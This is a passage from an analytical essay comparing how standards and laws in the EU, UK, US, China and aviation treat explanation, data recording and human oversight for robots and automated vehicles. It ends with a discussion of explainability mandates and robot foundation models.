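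ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to learned components in road vehicles. It describes how to manage their data, training, testing and monitoring after release, and calls for an argument that the component is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the topics a safety case must address but does not set a pass mark or prescribe any technology. A developer could meet either standard with an opaque network, as long as the safety argument holds without anyone interpreting the network's internal workings.

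### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001 (2021) is the standard that deals most directly with explanations. It defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Requiring information to be honest and relevant to causes comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, though the standard does not prescribe experiments to test whether an explanation is faithful.

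The standard sets separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users of a delivery robot, the levels could work like this:

| Level | What the standard asks for | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works and what it will do in typical situations | A leaflet says that the robot stops for people |
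| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A training program simulates a busy pavement |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the system just did, when the user asks | "I stopped because someone is in the doorway" |
| 4 | An answer about what the system would do in a given situation | "If the doorway were clear, I would go on" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the situation | The robot explains more to a new user than to an experienced one |

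Explanations of individual decisions begin only at level 3. For investigators, the lower levels cover records of what happened, and the higher levels add the reasons for decisions, much as the ethical black box does. A system can score 5 for users and 1 for investigators. Separate scores are useful because a robot that explains itself to customers but keeps no log would help them and leave investigators with very little information.

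The standard does not specify which level a robot needs, so a buyer or regulator has to set the minimum. A company can use the standard to set requirements for a new system or assess an existing one. A higher level isn't always safer, since a continuous explanation could distract an operator who has three seconds to act.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets two groups of objectives for explanations. The first covers explanations that help engineers, certifiers and investigators understand a model during development or after a flight. The second covers explanations for the people who use the system during operation.

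An engineer working on a system that finds the runway in camera images might need to know whether it relies on the painted markings or on the grass beside them, and can spend a day finding out. A pilot on approach needs to know within seconds whether to trust the position on the display. Under the guidance, the company should therefore decide what the pilot's explanation contains, how detailed it is and when it appears. The company should also ensure that the explanation is valid, which few other standards or laws call for, and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

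EASA's guidance is not binding, and it covers only systems that assist people or work with them, not more autonomous ones. EASA's most detailed demands for explanations therefore apply where someone is present to use the explanations, and they would not carry over easily to a driverless delivery robot.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it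 too much, and override or stop it.

For a surgical robot, Article 13 gives rights to the hospital but not the patient. It doesn't clearly require an explanation of each movement, because a good manual and a display of the robot's confidence might be enough for surgeons to interpret what the robot does. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as a refusal of credit. This right covers only systems on a particular list and decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not help a pedestrian hit by a robot.

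Article 14 assumes that a person who understands a system can step in. Experiments on takeovers suggest that whether the person can do so depends mainly on how much time they have. A stop button and an accurate manual could satisfy the article's wording without giving a safety driver a realistic chance to prevent a collision.

None of these duties applied yet in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Robots mostly belong to the second group, but their treatment depends on the kind of product:

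| Robot | How the AI Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Articles 13 and 14 apply directly from August 2028 if it is high-risk |
| Warehouse robot | Machinery law has to incorporate the equivalent requirements by August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules |

For cars, the AI Act has only ever required rule-makers to take its requirements into account. They can consider a requirement and still decide against it, so the Act does not guarantee that a self-driving car will ever have to meet Article 13. The wording for machinery is stronger, since the new rules must "reflect" the relevant requirements. Even for surgical robots, the Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

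The postponement also affects sales after the deadline. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not change significantly. A surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without the transparency Article 13 requires. This exemption gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid a significant redesign.

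The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether many systems are high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risk, and the law's preamble excludes features meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A company might describe a display of the robot's reasons as user assistance. The display would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered people, for example if a false message led a helper to reach into the path of a moving arm.

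### Machinery law asks for a reason

Warehouse robots and robot arms come under machinery law. The 2006 Machinery Directive, which still applied in October 2026, requires only that software faults do not lead to hazardous situations. Adler and Klaes note that the standards supporting it assume hand-written programs, so a manufacturer can hardly use them to show that a learned safety function complies.

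The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, contains the clearest requirement for robot explanations in any of these laws. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must communicate their planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", to operators in a way they can understand. This requirement is in the section on ergonomics and includes no test of whether the stated reason is true. A robot that announced "turning left to avoid a pallet" would seem to comply even if it had turned for some other reason.

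The regulation also requires such machines to record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine or send it to a safe position.

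Lawmakers argued for months over whether to add the AI Act's duties to those in existing product laws. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products, from toys to medical devices, because sectoral laws already covered them. The dispute nearly stopped the deal, which in the end exempted only machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act for a safety component and under machinery law for the whole machine.

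*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the move leaves a gap until August 2028. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to detect a worker, the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

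The gap exists for duties such as checking training data, but the forklift is not the best example of it. From January 2027 the recording duty could cover the forklift's braking decisions, although it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving". The machine keeps the data only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when an authority asks, so the duty gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it. Social Europe's worry is therefore justified more by this limit on access than by missing data.

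### What automated cars have to record

United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else, and it binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins to stop by itself. Experimenters commonly allow drivers seven seconds.

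The vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as switching the system on or off, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. Each entry has a time, a date and, where appropriate, a reason from a short list, such as driver braking or system failure. The entries establish who was in control, which matters for liability, but they do not show why the planner chose a path.

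If the Uber car in Tempe had carried only this recorder, investigators would have known that the automation was driving but would not have seen the software's changing labels. The log's timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and the Tempe software changed its prediction several times in about a second. Ordinary crash recorders, which the EU also requires in new cars, also record speed and braking in the seconds before impact, but not what the software perceived.

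EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles with no driver. Manufacturers must show through documents, audits and tests that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must record a similar list of events, including requests to a remote operator. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general, which would also require a safety case, company audits and monitoring on the road.

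### Britain, the United States and China

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles the government uses to judge self-driving vehicles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, lets regulators demand data, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. The act doesn't require vehicles to explain their decisions. Most of it was not yet in force in October 2026, and the government was aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027.

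Companies are already selling explanations as a way to win approval. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Ignite and Oxford Semantic Technologies plan to offer software that compares a vehicle's actions with traffic rules in simulation and gives engineers a "white box". The software could supply useful evidence of lawful driving, but checking an action against the Highway Code justifies the action without explaining how a neural network chose it. The article gives only the companies' own claims.

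No US federal law requires an automated car to explain its decisions or requires a safety case before release. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Another rule specifies what a crash recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one. Recent policy has loosened other requirements, including those for brake pedals in driverless vehicles. Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* criticises these changes.

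China's national standard GB 44497, in force since January 2026, requires automated cars to store data on the vehicle's motion, the state of the driving system and the surroundings. Under the transport ministry's 2023 trial guidance, commercial services such as robotaxis should keep at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident, including what the vehicle perceived and how it responded. That would have been enough for an investigator to follow the whole sequence in Tempe. The guidance also calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis.

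### The requirements side by side

| Instrument | Explanation of a decision | General transparency | Recorded data | Human oversight | Safety argument | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| ISO 21448 | No | No | Monitoring after release | No | Yes | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Monitoring after release | No | Yes | No |
| UL 4600 | No | No | Monitoring after release | No | Yes | No |
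| IEEE 7001 | At higher levels | Yes | At higher levels | No | Evidence for certifiers | No |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not for a robot's movements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risk management and technical file | From 2027–28; not directly for cars or machinery |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Planned actions, where relevant | Instructions | Yes | For autonomous mobile machines | Risk assessment and technical file | From January 2027 |
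| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No | Instructions | Yes | If there is a remote operator | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Only why control changed | Information for drivers | Yes | Driver takes over | Yes | Where countries apply it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No | No | Yes | Depends on the vehicle | Vehicle must pass a safety test | Yes, but mostly not yet in force |
| US federal rules | No | No | Crash reports | No | No | Yes |
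| China, GB 44497 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China, transport guidance | No | No | Yes | Yes | Safety plan | No |

The binding rules mostly require data, while the standards mostly call for an argument. In guidance for the University of York, Omeiza and Kunze criticised rules on explainability, including the "right to explanation" in European data protection law, for being too general and setting no specific requirements for autonomous driving. The Machinery Regulation is now more specific, but it applies only to machines.

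### Should the law require explainable cars?

Marco Sanchi argues in a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Society* that explainability should be a foundational requirement for self-driving cars. In *Rethinking Explanations through the Law* (2026), his doctoral thesis on EU law, he calls this "systemic" explainability because explanations affect the whole field of autonomous driving and not just one group of users. He warns that gaps in regulation could leave vehicles "opaque, dangerous and unpredictable", and wants the law to make them accountable, transparent, safe and trustworthy.

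The argument is strongest on accountability. If a car kills someone, the family can reasonably demand an explanation, whatever the fleet's average record. A company that designed its system with no way to provide one can say that nobody knows, and only a duty that applies before release prevents this. The Tempe investigation shows how useful such an explanation can be.

The explanation of the Tempe crash came from logs and design documents. Investigators could have reached it under a duty to record data and disclose the design, without a requirement that the model be explainable. Opacity is also less closely tied to danger than Sanchi's wording suggests. Waymo has a good crash record, although no rule required its cars' decisions to be explainable.

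The alternative is performance-based regulation, which sets a level of safety and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The British goal of matching a careful and competent driver is an example. Adler and Klaes's criticism of older safety standards is a good reason for this approach. Those standards sort safety functions into integrity levels according to risk, then list the development methods each level requires. The lists don't state how effective each method is, so nobody can work out which methods would be equally effective for a neural network.

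At the highest safety level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times that it has to act. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common image classifiers at between one in ten and one in a thousand, which is at least ten times too high for that level. They propose that manufacturers choose measures for each system and argue in an assurance case that these are sufficient. For example, if a robot detects workers with an infrared camera, the manufacturer has to state the assumption that their clothes do not hide their body heat, and the site may have to restrict what they wear.

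A law that simply required explanations would repeat the mistake of the old lists by prescribing a method without evidence of how much risk it removes. A company could comply by adding guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned, or by adding written explanations that the planner does not use.

Performance rules are also hard to apply, because someone has to measure the performance before release. The EU's 2022 regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take 34 years to do this, so the regulator has to rely on other evidence as well.

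The two approaches are compatible if the law treats an explanation as a claim that needs evidence. A company could omit explanations from its case for release, but if it relied on one, it would have to show that changing the stated cause changes the robot's action in scenes the assessor chooses. Separately, every company would have to give investigators and injured people access to accident data. This would give Sanchi most of the accountability he wants, though not his foundational requirement.

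In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changed little except the dates. She would probably oppose any new duty. Her criticism is of the act in general, but it has some force here because Article 13 will impose costs whether or not the transparency it produces makes a robot safer.

### What robot foundation models can offer

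Robot foundation models are large networks trained on varied data so that they can adapt to many tasks and machines. Vision-language-action models are the best-known kind. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) used 149 criteria for industrial use to assess 324 robot foundation models that can handle objects. The criteria apply to both the models and the tools around them, and include safety, speed, perception and the cost of integration.

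A pipeline built on language models made the 48,276 judgements, and the researchers checked them against experts' judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one area and poorly in the rest. The researchers, two of whom work at Siemens, conclude that progress now depends less on benchmark scores than on combining safety, real-time operation and the other requirements in systems that people can audit.

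These results are an overview, not a legal assessment. The pipeline could misjudge individual models. A model can also fail many criteria and still be suitable for one simple job. Manufacturers can add missing functions, for example with an external program that records commands, limits the arm's speed or stops the robot, so a foundation model does not need its own logging or stop button.

Explanations are harder to add from outside the model. Kube and colleagues define a robot foundation model by its varied inputs, flexible outputs and ability to adapt. They say that planning models may generate explanations, and that models combining planning with control may be able to explain failures, but their definition requires neither. A model that turns images directly into joint movements meets the definition without giving any reasons for its actions, and a model that writes reasons may not act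 on them. The Machinery Regulation calls for operators to be told what the robot is about to do and why, and either model could fail to give them a true account.

The rule about tasks may be a bigger obstacle. The regulation requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. A fence or a software limit can confine its movement, but its tasks are harder to limit because the field's goal, as Kube and colleagues describe it, is a robot that takes on new tasks from an instruction or a demonstration, without further engineering. If a factory worker tells such a robot to empty a bin that the risk assessment didn't mention, the manufacturer has to show either that this task was within the definition or that the robot would refuse it. An explanation of how the robot understood the instruction could help the worker catch a misunderstanding before the arm moves, but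 it would not show the manufacturer which tasks are safe.
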